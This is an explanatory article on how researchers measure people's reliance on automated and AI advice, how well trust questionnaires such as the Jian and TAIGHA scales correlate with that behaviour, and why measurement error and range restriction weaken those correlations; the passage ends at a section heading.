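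The judge matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it and in 75.5% of the 948 where the judge did. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Dividing it by the 30.1% of cases in which the judge would have disagreed without seeing the recommendation gives a switch fraction of about 19%, though values from 6% to 32% are plausible given the uncertainty in the difference alone. Most of the agreement was there without the recommendation, so the 75.5% rate doesn't show that the judge usually deferred to the algorithm.

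Economists use the same calculation to study persuasion. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action after receiving a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. They prove that, under certain conditions, this rate equals (rate with the message − rate without it) ÷ (1 − rate without it). With automated advice, the message is the recommendation and the action is giving the aid's answer.

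One condition is that the advice is randomly assigned, so that the groups would otherwise have behaved alike. Another is that everyone assigned the advice sees it. If some people never read it, the formula gives only a lower bound on the share it would persuade. The aid must also not influence decisions made without it. This is harder to ensure when the same person works with and without advice, as in the court trial, because a judge who learns what the algorithm tends to recommend may apply that knowledge in hearings where no advice is given.

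The remaining condition is that advice never drives anyone away from the answer it recommends. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) notes that this rules out a backlash caused by distrust, annoyance or a feeling of coercion. This is an awkward assumption for research on trust. Suppose a group has a baseline of 74%, abandons 5% of the answers that would have matched the advice, and ends at 87% agreement. The formula gives a switch fraction of 50%, but the group must have switched in 64% of the disagreements.

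#### How *Beyond AI advice* infers acceptance

Berger and colleagues used control groups for four of their ten datasets, in which different people had judged the cases with and without AI advice. For each case, they divided the change in agreement with the AI by the share of the control group that disagreed with it, which is the most that agreement could have risen. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI and 30% of the advised group did, the acceptance rate for that case would be 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. They then averaged the rates separately for correct and incorrect advice. Like Jun and Lee, they assume that people do not abandon advice they already agree with.

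Some cases don't yield a usable ratio. When everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero. They also set it to zero when people who received advice agreed with the AI less often than the control group did, which they interpret as rejecting the advice. Both rules can distort the average. A case with no room for change gives no information about acceptance, so counting it as zero lowers the average. If the true rate is 50% in eight cases and everyone in the control group already agrees with the AI in two more, the average is 40%.

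Setting negative changes to zero has the opposite effect, because it removes chance differences in one direction only. Suppose advice has no effect in two cases, and 60% of people would agree with the AI in each. By chance, agreement rises from 50% to 70% in one case, which gives an acceptance rate of 40%, and falls from 70% to 50% in the other, which is set to zero. The average acceptance rate is then 20%, even though the advice had no effect. Pooling the two cases before dividing gives the correct rate of zero. Chance differences this large are quite possible in the hotel-review data, where only five people in the control group judged each review. The two distortions may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

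A control group also gives a baseline for the group as a whole, not for each participant. Two participants who both end at 87% agreement could have baselines of 74% and 86%, and the comparison would not show which of them had relied on the aid. This is a serious problem for relating agreement to each person's reported trust. Researchers can instead have every participant judge some cases without advice, but each participant needs to judge many. With 20 such cases and a true baseline of 74%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points, more than the 13 points that advice added in the example.

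## How is reported trust measured?

An agreement rate describes only what people did. To find out whether it rises and falls with trust, researchers need to measure that attitude separately, usually with a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it this way. The questions cover different things in different questionnaires, which affects how closely the scores match behaviour.

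### Trust in what?

A trust score can refer to a person's general tendency to trust machines, their trust in one system so far, or their trust in a single recommendation. These can differ within the same person. For example, a doctor who is wary of computers may come to trust a diagnostic aid after months of good results, yet still doubt its recommendation for a particular patient.

Researchers call a person's general tendency to trust "propensity to trust", and often measure it before participants encounter the system. A six-item scale by Merritt and colleagues (2013) includes the statement "My tendency to trust machines is high", and a four-item scale by Frazier and colleagues (2013) covers trust in other people. For *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath, Lack and colleagues gave both scales to 270 people in the United States. Each participant then read about a system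 that had worked either well or badly: a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app.

People's tendency to trust other people had no clear relation to their trust in the application. Their tendency to trust machines was related to it only when the application had worked well, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with −0.09 to 0.15 when it had worked badly. A general tendency to trust may therefore be a poor predictor of people's trust in a system once they know it has failed.

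Most trust questionnaires ask about one system. Their scores are suited to comparison with the agreement rate for a whole session, since both summarize many cases. To study a single decision to accept or reject advice, researchers need a rating of that piece of advice, such as one collected after each trial. Other scales measure trust in a particular situation. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* reports that trust in a driving situation is separable from general trust in automation, and that scores differed between videos with and without a near failure.

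### The 12-item Jian scale

The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Participants rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. Different papers call this same questionnaire the Trust in Automation Scale, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey or the Trust between People and Automation scale.

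An earlier technical report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), describes how they built the scale. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped assemble a list of 96 words, and 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs for similarity. The researchers then grouped the words that people considered alike and wrote a statement for each group. For example, they wrote "The system is deceptive" for a group that included "deception", "lie" and "betray".

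Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, point out that the tests covered words and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. One statement, "I am familiar with the system", fits poorly with the rest. In McGrath and colleagues' data, it correlated only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total score, less than any other statement did. This is unsurprising, since people can be very familiar with a system they distrust.

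#### A three-item version

Twelve items are too many for frequent use. A participant who completed the full scale after each of 100 cases would give 1,200 answers. McGrath and colleagues therefore selected three statements, about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. They tested this short form against the full scale in two further studies, with 182 and 180 people.

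An assistant that had worked well scored higher on both versions, but the gap between good and bad assistants was wider on the short form. In the first of these studies, the bad assistant averaged 2.7 and the good one 5.2 on the short form, compared with 3.5 and 5.1 on the full scale. Levels of trust are therefore not comparable between studies that used different versions.

McGrath and colleagues also found that trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system. In their first two studies, models that included the full scale explained 70% to 88% of the variance in these intentions. But participants had read about either a good or a bad system, which widens the range of both trust and intentions and so strengthens the relation between them. The intention items, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", are also close in meaning to trust. The researchers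 had chosen the short form's items partly because they correlated with intentions. No participant in the four studies received advice and acted on it, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against real behaviour.

### Scales built from theory

Lee and See proposed that people base their trust in automation on what it does (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers made it (purpose). Chancey and colleagues (2017) adapted an older questionnaire to measure these three bases separately. Their scale and the Jian scale are both supposed to measure trust in automation, so people who score high on one should score high on the other.

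*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) checked this with data from four experiments, in which a total of 129 undergraduates performed flight-simulation tasks with an imperfect alert system and completed both questionnaires. The multilevel analysis separated differences between people from changes in the same person across trials. The two scales were only weakly related. The Jian trust items predicted all three Chancey scores to a small or moderate degree, and the distrust items predicted none.

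The choice of questionnaire could therefore affect the researchers' conclusions. In one of the experiments, participants who handled three tasks at once reported more trust in the alerts on the Jian scale than participants who handled two, but the Chancey scale showed no difference. Yamani and colleagues think the Chancey scale fits Lee and See's theory better. However, Chancey co-wrote the paper, and the researchers did not test which scale better predicts what people do.

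Another questionnaire, confusingly called the Trust in Automation (TiA) scale, defines trust partly as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), the questionnaire's final items do not capture its definition of trust.

Newer scales also measure feelings and social judgements. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, using surveys in China and the United States, with 1,546 people in the first round of analysis and 1,426 in the second. It has separate scores for emotional trust, trust in the system's competence, belief in its benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Two people who are equally confident in an assistant's competence could therefore score quite differently on the other measures.

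### Are the scores consistent?

Measurement reliability is the share of the variance in trust scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, such as random answers. Low reliability weakens any correlation between the scores and behaviour. Researchers usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, alpha was 0.94 to 0.95 for the full Jian scale and 0.97 for the short form.

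A high alpha does not prove that a questionnaire measures trust. Three statements that nearly repeat one another will produce a high value even if people are reporting how much they like the system. Alpha is also calculated from answers given in one sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would give the same answers a week later.

#### One dimension or two?

Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Each group, or factor, may reflect a separate attitude. If trust and distrust are opposites, one factor should account for all 12 items of the Jian scale once the distrust items are reverse-scored, but two factors should fit better if people can hold both attitudes at once.

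Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposites because, across words, ratings for trust and ratings for distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. This shows that a word like "honesty" suggests trust about as strongly as it suggests the absence of distrust, but not that a person who trusts a particular system must have little distrust of it.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the question with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot, for example, said that 50 is larger than 5,000. A two-factor model fitted the answers clearly better than a one-factor model. On one common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good, the two-factor model scored 0.952 and the one-factor model 0.887. On another, where below 0.06 is good, they scored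 0.103 and 0.157, so even the better model did not fit well on every measure.

Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against combining the 12 items into one score because it can hide large differences. A person who averages 6 on the trust items and 6.8 on the distrust items gets an overall score of 4, as does a person who averages 2 and 1.2. The first person may have seen a chatbot write good poems and invent scientific references, while the second may have no experience with it and no strong opinion.

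McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but consider the combined score usable because all the items are highly consistent. Both teams acknowledge that the second factor could come from the wording. All the distrust items are negative statements, and people who read carelessly or tend to agree with everything will answer them differently from the positive ones. Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two related differently to participants' emotions. This does not settle the matter, but reporting two scores is safer because researchers can still combine them later.

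### One behaviour, four correlations

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) compared several questionnaires against the same behaviour. They argue that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning what people think of a system's properties, rather than trust itself. On this view, "The system is reliable" describes the system, while "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" describes the person's attitude.

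Their own scale has five trust items and five distrust items about one piece of health advice. The language model GPT-4.1 generated 60 candidate items. The researchers cut these to 28 with automated methods, then to ten using ratings from ten experts. Thirty members of the public then checked that the wording was clear.

In a test of the scale, 385 people in the United Kingdom each read one description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They then saw advice from an AI model, chose again and completed the questionnaires.

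Kopka and colleagues measured reliance as switching to the AI's recommendation. They counted only the 146 people whose first choice differed from the recommendation, because the other 239 (62%) had already chosen it.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |
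| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |

These figures are from the journal version. In an earlier version with the same title, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) gave a correlation of 0.37 for the trust items.

Every row covers the same people and the same choices, so the correlations differ only because the questionnaires do. A researcher who had measured only propensity would have found almost no relation between trust and reliance, but with the TAIGHA trust items the relation was moderate.

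The 0.11 gap between the TAIGHA trust items and the Jian scale could be due to chance. If the two questionnaires are as closely related among the 146 people as in the full sample, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.23. The 0.28 gap between the trust items and propensity is too large to dismiss as chance. The trust items also predicted switching better than the distrust items did, even ignoring the minus sign for distrust.

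Kopka and colleagues suggest that their scale did better than the Jian scale because it concerns people's own thoughts and feelings about the advice. The wording and timing of the items could also explain the difference. Several items mention following or relying on the advice, and participants answered them just after deciding whether to do so. Someone who had just switched to follow the advice might report feeling comfortable with it partly to be consistent. This would raise the correlation without making the questionnaire a better measure of trust before the choice.

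Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variance in switching. Each participant made only one decision that counted, and a single yes-or-no outcome is a crude measure of how ready a person is to rely on advice. Kopka and colleagues add that people may rely on advice in ways that switching doesn't measure, such as following only part of it.

### What distorts the answers

A questionnaire's wording can raise or lower scores. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. In the TAIGHA study, average ratings of the trust items were also fairly high, from 3.55 to 3.78 out of 5. When many people score near the top, a questionnaire cannot easily distinguish those who trust a system from those who trust it completely.

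Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of established questionnaires, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They made a similar change in their own study. People may react differently to the new term, so evidence about the original questionnaire may not apply to the altered one.

Participants may also give the answers they think are polite or expected. Jian and colleagues found that when people rated words in relation to distrust of other people, their ratings were less extreme than those for trust. This may be a sign of politeness, perhaps because judging people in terms of distrust felt unpleasant. Ratings for machines did not show this pattern, which suggests that politeness may be a smaller problem there. Participants may still feel other pressures, such as wanting to please researchers who built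 the system.

#### When to ask

Answers to a questionnaire at the end of a session may reflect how the whole session went. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), one of the four that Yamani and colleagues combined, participants steered a simulated aircraft and monitored its engines with the help of an alert system that was 70% reliable. When the steering was harder, they reported less trust in the alerts, although the system was just as reliable. A demanding task can also change how often people follow advice. Workload could therefore make trust scores and agreement rise or fall together, even if neither affected the other.

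Asking about trust after every trial gives a more detailed record, and a single question such as "How much do you trust this recommendation?" takes only seconds to answer. But researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha from one item, so they need repeated ratings or another check to estimate how noisy the answers are. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single items, partly because many are used in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

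The timing of the rating also matters. If participants rate their trust before making the final choice, the question may prompt them to think harder about the advice and choose differently. If they rate it after learning whether the advice was right, the rating partly reflects the outcome. A person who accepts a wrong recommendation, learns of the error and then gives a low rating will appear to have followed advice they did not trust.

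## What correlation should be expected if trust does drive agreement?

A correlation (r) describes how closely two scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If trust leads people to follow advice, people who report more trust should agree with the advice more often, so the correlation should be positive. But it should be well below 1, because people also follow advice for other reasons, both scores contain random error, and much of the agreement would occur without the advice.

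Research on other attitudes gives a rough benchmark. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) combined 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure. Correlations were lower when people felt more pressure or found the behaviour harder.

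### How random error lowers a correlation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a way to work out how much random error weakens a correlation. The attenuation formula is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The true r is the correlation researchers would find if neither measure contained random error.

Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, describe two researchers who study how perceptual speed relates to general mental ability. Each tests 3,000 people, but one finds a correlation of 0.45 and the other 0.30. The first used long tests with reliabilities of 0.90, and the second used short tests with reliabilities of 0.60. The true correlation is 0.50 in both studies, but measurement error lowers it to 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.45 in the first and 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.30 in the second.

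### A worked example with 20 cases

A person's willingness to switch is the switch fraction they would have over an unlimited number of disagreements. Suppose it averages 0.5 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and its true correlation with trust is 0.5. Suppose also that the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, each person judges 20 cases, and everyone has the baseline agreement of 74% from the earlier example.

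The reliability of each behavioural measure is the share of its total variance that reflects real differences between people rather than chance.

| Step | Agreement rate | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Variance from real differences | (0.26 × 0.25)² = 0.0042 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Cases counted per person | 20 | 0.26 × 20 = 5.2 |
| Variance from chance | (0.87 × 0.13 − 0.0042) ÷ 20 = 0.0054 | (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.0625) ÷ 5.2 = 0.0361 |
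| Reliability | 0.0042 ÷ (0.0042 + 0.0054) = 0.44 | 0.0625 ÷ (0.0625 + 0.0361) = 0.63 |
| Expected r with reported trust | 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.44) = 0.31 | 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.63) = 0.38 |

The chance variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of cases. That row includes a subtraction because people's rates differ, which makes the average chance variance slightly smaller than if everyone had the same rate.

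A researcher should therefore expect a correlation of 0.31 between the agreement rate and reported trust, even though the true correlation between trust and willingness to switch is 0.5. Measurement error in the questionnaire explains little of the difference, since a perfect questionnaire would raise the expected correlation only to 0.33.

The agreement rate is less reliable than the switch fraction, despite using four times as many cases, because the number of disagreements varies by chance. Two people might both switch in half of their disagreements. One initially matches the aid's recommendation in 16 of the 20 cases, switches in two of the other four, and ends at 90% agreement. The other initially matches it in 12, switches in four of the other eight, and ends at 80%. Their agreement rates differ by ten points through luck, even though their switch fractions are the same. If everyone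 had the same number of disagreements, the two measures would rank people identically and have the same reliability.

The reliability figure for the switch fraction is slightly too high because it was calculated as if everyone had 5.2 disagreements. About one person in five would have three or fewer, and their switch fractions would be very noisy. Allowing for this lowers the reliability to about 0.59 and the expected correlation to 0.36.

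If each person judged 100 cases, the expected correlation would rise to about 0.42 for the agreement rate and 0.45 for the switch fraction. With this questionnaire, the expected correlation could not exceed 0.47, however many cases people judged. If each person had only one disagreement, the reliability of switching would be 0.25 and the expected correlation 0.24. Kopka and colleagues' study of health advice had one decision per person, so its correlation of 0.35 between trust and switching is stronger than it looks.

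### When people differ in skill

The example gave everyone the same baseline agreement, but people who are better at a task match an accurate aid more often even without seeing its advice. Suppose people's unaided accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the aid is right in 90% of cases. If errors are independent, each extra ten points of accuracy adds eight points to a person's baseline agreement.

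If skill is unrelated to trust and to willingness to switch, the agreement rate's expected correlation with reported trust falls from 0.31 to 0.29. The switch fraction's expected correlation falls by only about 0.01, because skill affects how many disagreements a person has but not how they respond to them.

The expected correlation for the agreement rate falls much further if skilled people trust the aid less. If skill and trust have a correlation of −0.3, and skill is related to switching only through trust, it falls to 0.19, while the expected correlation for the switch fraction stays close to its earlier value. Skilled people switch less often, but more of their initial answers already match the aid's, which raises their agreement rate and partly hides their lower trust.

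The agreement rate becomes more reliable when people differ in skill. In the version where skill is unrelated to trust, reliability rises from 0.44 to 0.54, because differences in skill persist when people judge more cases. High reliability therefore doesn't mean the agreement rate is a good measure of trust, since what it measures consistently is partly skill.

Researchers can try to remove this effect by measuring skill and including it in a regression, but how well this works depends on how accurately they measure skill. Schmidt and Hunter describe a regression in which verbal, spatial and quantitative abilities seemed to predict job performance beyond what general mental ability predicted. When the researchers corrected the correlations for random error, the extra contributions fell to zero. In a study of trust, a short, noisy skill test would leave some of the effect of skill in the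 results.

### When people hardly differ in trust

A correlation also depends on how much people vary. If everyone trusts an aid about equally, differences in trust can't explain much of the difference in their behaviour, even if trust is the reason they all follow it. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate range restriction with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.40 when they kept only people in the upper half for test scores, and to 0.41 when they instead kept only those in the upper half for performance. Selecting people on a third measure closely related to the test had about the same effect.

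Similar selection can occur unintentionally in research on trust. For example, people who strongly distrust an optional aid may never turn it on, so a study of its users will contain mostly people who trust it.

If the relation is linear and the random variation around it is constant, then:

restricted r = kR ÷ √(1 − R² + k²R²)

Here R is the correlation in the full group, and k is the standard deviation of trust in the restricted group divided by that in the full group. If the standard deviation of trust in the worked example halves, the true correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The reliability of the questionnaire also falls, from 0.9 to 0.69, because the real differences in trust shrink while the random error stays the same. These two changes, together with a small loss of reliability in the behavioural measures, lower the expected correlation from 0.31 to 0.14 for the agreement rate and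 from 0.38 to 0.17 for the switch fraction.

A very accurate aid can reduce how much people's behaviour varies. Suppose the aid is right in 95% of cases, and people switch to its advice in 95% of disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Even if the true correlation stayed at 0.5, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.21 for both measures. Few people reject the advice, so with 20 cases it is hard to distinguish someone who would rarely reject it from someone who never would.

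An experiment that compares conditions works best when everyone responds in the same way, but a study that correlates scores across people needs them to respond differently. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes this conflict for psychological tasks in general. In the Stroop task, for example, people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. Nearly everyone shows this effect, so it replicates well but does little to distinguish one person from another.

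In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge and colleagues gave seven such tasks to groups of students twice, three weeks apart. Reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were surprisingly low for such widely used tasks. They were low mainly because people differed little from one another, rather than because of large measurement errors. Similarly, an experiment may clearly show that people follow an accurate aid more than an inaccurate one, yet be poorly suited to testing whether people who trust a given aid more also follow it more.

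Researchers can estimate the correlation in a more varied group by reversing the formula above, as in RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*, a manual page for statistical software. But they need to know how much trust varies in that group. When Dunbar and Linn applied the correction to the group they had selected by test score, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.58, close to the original 0.60. When selection had depended on the third measure but they corrected as if it had depended on the test score, the result was only 0.54.

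Range restriction can even reverse a comparison between two measures. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, one test has a correlation of 0.50 with performance and a second has a correlation of 0.45. Among people who scored in the top 30% on the first test, the correlations are 0.29 and 0.33, so the first test wrongly appears to be the weaker predictor. Similarly, a study that recruited people with high scores on one trust questionnaire could underestimate how well that questionnaire predicts agreement compared with another.

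A study can also artificially widen the range, which raises the correlation. McGrath and colleagues' studies did this by describing good systems to some participants and bad ones to others.

### Asking about the right thing

The correlation also depends on whether the questionnaire and the behaviour concern the same thing. Psychologists faced this problem with attitudes in general after Allan Wicker's 1969 review reported that correlations between attitudes and behaviour are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". Wicker doubted that people had stable attitudes that guided their actions.

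Ajzen and Fishbein replied that researchers had often compared broad attitudes with single, narrow acts. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) sets out their principle of compatibility. Any behaviour involves an action, a target, a context and a time, and an attitude predicts it best when the attitude question specifies all four in the same way, whether broadly or narrowly. For example, an attitude to "technology" has a much broader target than accepting a particular program's diagnosis of a patient this afternoon.

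#### One act or many

A general attitude should predict the sum of many acts better than any one of them, because people can express the same attitude in different ways. For example, two people who like their church equally may support it differently, one with money and the other with time. In a 1974 study of religion by Fishbein and Ajzen, participants reported which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. Attitudes to religion usually predicted single behaviours poorly, but their correlations with the total were 0.61 to 0.71.

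The agreement rate adds up many decisions, but they are all repetitions of one kind of act. Adding them up reduces random error, but it doesn't cover the other ways in which people show trust, such as checking the aid less or choosing to use it at all. Ajzen and colleagues argue that a varied set of behaviours is both more reliable than a single behaviour and a more valid measure of a general attitude.

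#### Matching the question to the act

Researchers who want to predict a single kind of act can instead ask about that act. The best evidence for this comes from eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude question matched the behaviour. Kraus combined them and found an average correlation with behaviour of 0.54 for attitudes to the behaviour itself and 0.13 for general attitudes. An earlier review by Ajzen and Fishbein also found that studies with better-matched measures reported higher correlations between attitude and behaviour, and the degree of match correlated at 0.83 with the size of those correlations.

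A person's general tendency to trust machines should weakly predict agreement with a particular aid, and trust in that aid should predict it better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI advice. It cites earlier studies in which the general tendency to trust did not predict reliance, and instead tests whether trust in the AI, reported after one decision, predicts switching on the next.

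A trust rating for one recommendation and the decision to accept or reject it have the same target, context and time, but each is a single noisy observation. The lower reliability may cancel out the increase in correlation expected from the close match.

The question can also become too specific to measure trust. "I would accept this program's answer when I disagree with it" may predict switching very well, but it measures an intention, and people under orders may intend to follow a program they don't trust. The correlation would then be higher because the question measures something closer to the behaviour than trust is.

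#### How well the evidence transfers

Some of the high correlations in attitude research may overstate the correlation to expect between trust and agreement. In the religion study, and in several studies of exercise and drug use that Ajzen and colleagues describe, participants reported both their attitudes and their own behaviour. People who want to appear consistent may adjust one answer to fit the other. Trust researchers usually record behaviour with a computer, which removes this source of correlation.

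Comparisons between questionnaires and laboratory tasks give much lower figures. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations of 0 to 0.20 for self-control, empathy, emotional intelligence, creativity and willingness to take risks. One reason they give is low reliability. Another is that questionnaires measure how people say they usually behave, whereas tasks measure what they do in one unusual, tightly controlled situation, often while trying their best. A questionnaire about the aid used in the experiment avoids part of this mismatch, so these figures are probably too low for trust.

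Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people have direct experience and a personal stake. In a 1977 study by Regan and Fazio, students rated their interest in several kinds of puzzle and could then choose which to work on. The correlations between interest and behaviour were 0.51 and 0.54 for students who had tried the puzzles beforehand, but 0.22 and 0.20 for those who had only seen descriptions and solved examples. In a 1982 study by Sivacek and Crano, students reported their attitudes to a proposed compulsory exam and could then sign a petition or volunteer to oppose it. For single actions, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.74 among the third of students with the most at stake and 0.24 to 0.42 among the third with the least. The correlation between reported trust and agreement should therefore be weaker in an experiment where participants are new to an aid and lose nothing by following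 bad advice than in a study of experienced users whose work depends on the aid.

### Interpreting a low correlation

Trust may have a substantial effect on agreement even if reported trust and agreement correlate at only 0.2 or 0.3. In the worked example, the observed correlation is 0.31 when the true correlation is 0.5, and it falls to 0.14 if people's trust varies half as much. Chance can lower the observed correlation further in a small sample, and Schmidt and Hunter note that it can even make it negative when the true correlation is positive.

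Researchers who know the reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of their product. Schmidt and Hunter strongly favour this correction and defend it against critics who call the results hypothetical. They explain that a corrected correlation can exceed 1 because of sampling error or because the researcher chose the wrong reliability coefficient. Their argument is sound for random error, but it does not cover an agreement rate that consistently measures something other than trust. In the example above, if skilled people trust the aid less, the correction raises the correlation from 0.19 to only 0.28, far short of 0.5. Dang and colleagues also report that correcting for low reliability does not always bring questionnaires and behaviour closer together.

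A low correlation is more informative if the study had little noise and a wide range of trust. Suppose a large study gives each person 100 cases, uses a questionnaire about the aid itself, and finds that trust varies as much as in the worked example. If the correlation between trust and the switch fraction is 0.05 rather than the expected 0.45, trust as measured by that questionnaire explains little of why some people switch more than others.

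Even then, trust could affect each person's decisions from one moment to the next. Dang and colleagues describe a study of self-control in which people's performance on a short task, repeated during the day, predicted how much they snacked in the following hour. People who did better on the task overall did not snack less than others. Likewise, everyone might follow an aid more when they trust it more than usual, even if people who generally rate it higher follow it no more than others. To test this, researchers need to measure both trust and behaviour repeatedly in the same people.

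The correlation can be low even when trust drives agreement, but a person's agreement rate is then still a poor indicator of how much they trust the aid. In the original worked example, where trust drives switching and everyone is equally skilled, the agreement rate has a correlation of 0.33 with trust itself, so only about 11% of the variance in agreement is related to trust.

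## What correlations have studies found, and why do they differ so much?

Researchers have reported correlations between trust and reliance ranging from −0.23 to 0.95. Comparisons between people mostly give weak or moderate correlations, and the average in the main review is about 0.15. The correlations near 0.9 come instead from averaging many decisions before comparing them with trust.

### The average across earlier studies

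Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of an annual human-factors conference for papers that measured both reported trust and dependence. Patton accepted any trust questionnaire, no matter when participants completed it. Dependence could mean turning the automation on or agreeing with it, but Patton excluded papers that reported only how accurate people's decisions were.

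Ten papers provided 25 correlations across people. The table follows Meyer in using "compliance" for how people respond to alerts and "reliance" for how they respond when there is no alert. "Use" means turning the automation on.

| Paper | People | Behaviour | Correlations with reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues (2020) | 360 | compliance | 0.30, 0.09 |
| Chien and colleagues (2020), by group | 120 each | compliance | 0.27, 0.17, 0.44 |
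| Davenport and Bustamante (2010) | 100 | compliance | −0.06 |
| Davenport and Bustamante (2010) | 100 | reliance | 0.17 |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022) | 58 or 98 | compliance | −0.11, −0.22, −0.03 |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022) | 58 or 98 | reliance | 0.14, 0.20, 0.13 |
| Lee and Moray (1992) | 18 | use | −0.23, −0.18, −0.17 |
| Muir and Moray (1996) | 6 | use | −0.16, 0.71 |
| Pharmer and colleagues (2021) | 72 | compliance | 0.45 |
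| Tenhundfeld and colleagues (2020) | 23 | use | 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues (2011) | 25 or 26 | reliance | 0.15, 0.11, 0.21 |
| Wickens and colleagues (2020) | 26 | reliance | 0.47 |
| Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) | 80 | reliance | 0.31 |

Patton reports a weighted average correlation of 0.15, so trust explains about 2% of the variance in dependence. In the dissertation's discussion, Patton gives 0.13 instead, without explaining the difference. The unweighted average of the 25 correlations is also 0.15. Weighting them by the number of people gives 0.16, and giving each of the ten papers equal weight gives 0.23, mainly because Huegli and colleagues' six low correlations then count as one.

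All these averages are low, and in the journal version Patton and Wickens conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. But trust could still have a real effect, because noise lowers the observed correlations. With as much noise as in the earlier example of 20 cases per person, observed correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 would correspond to true correlations of about 0.24 and 0.37.

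#### Small and overlapping samples

Both ends of the range come from small samples. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six operators, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Their other experiment, also with six operators, gave −0.16. Comparisons between people therefore provide little support for their conclusion that trust and use are closely related. The lowest correlation, −0.23, comes from Lee and Moray's 18 participants and has an interval from about −0.63 to 0.27.

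Chance probably does not explain all the variation. When the 25 correlations are weighted by sample size, sampling error accounts for roughly a third of their variance. This estimate is rough because it treats each correlation as coming from a separate group of people. Chien and colleagues' five correlations seem to count the same 360 people three times, once for each of two degrees of automation and once more in three groups of 120. Those five correlations make up half of the total sample size, so this one study strongly influences any average weighted by sample size.

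Differences between trust questionnaires, like those that Yamani and colleagues and the TAIGHA study found, add to the spread too.

#### Alerts and silence

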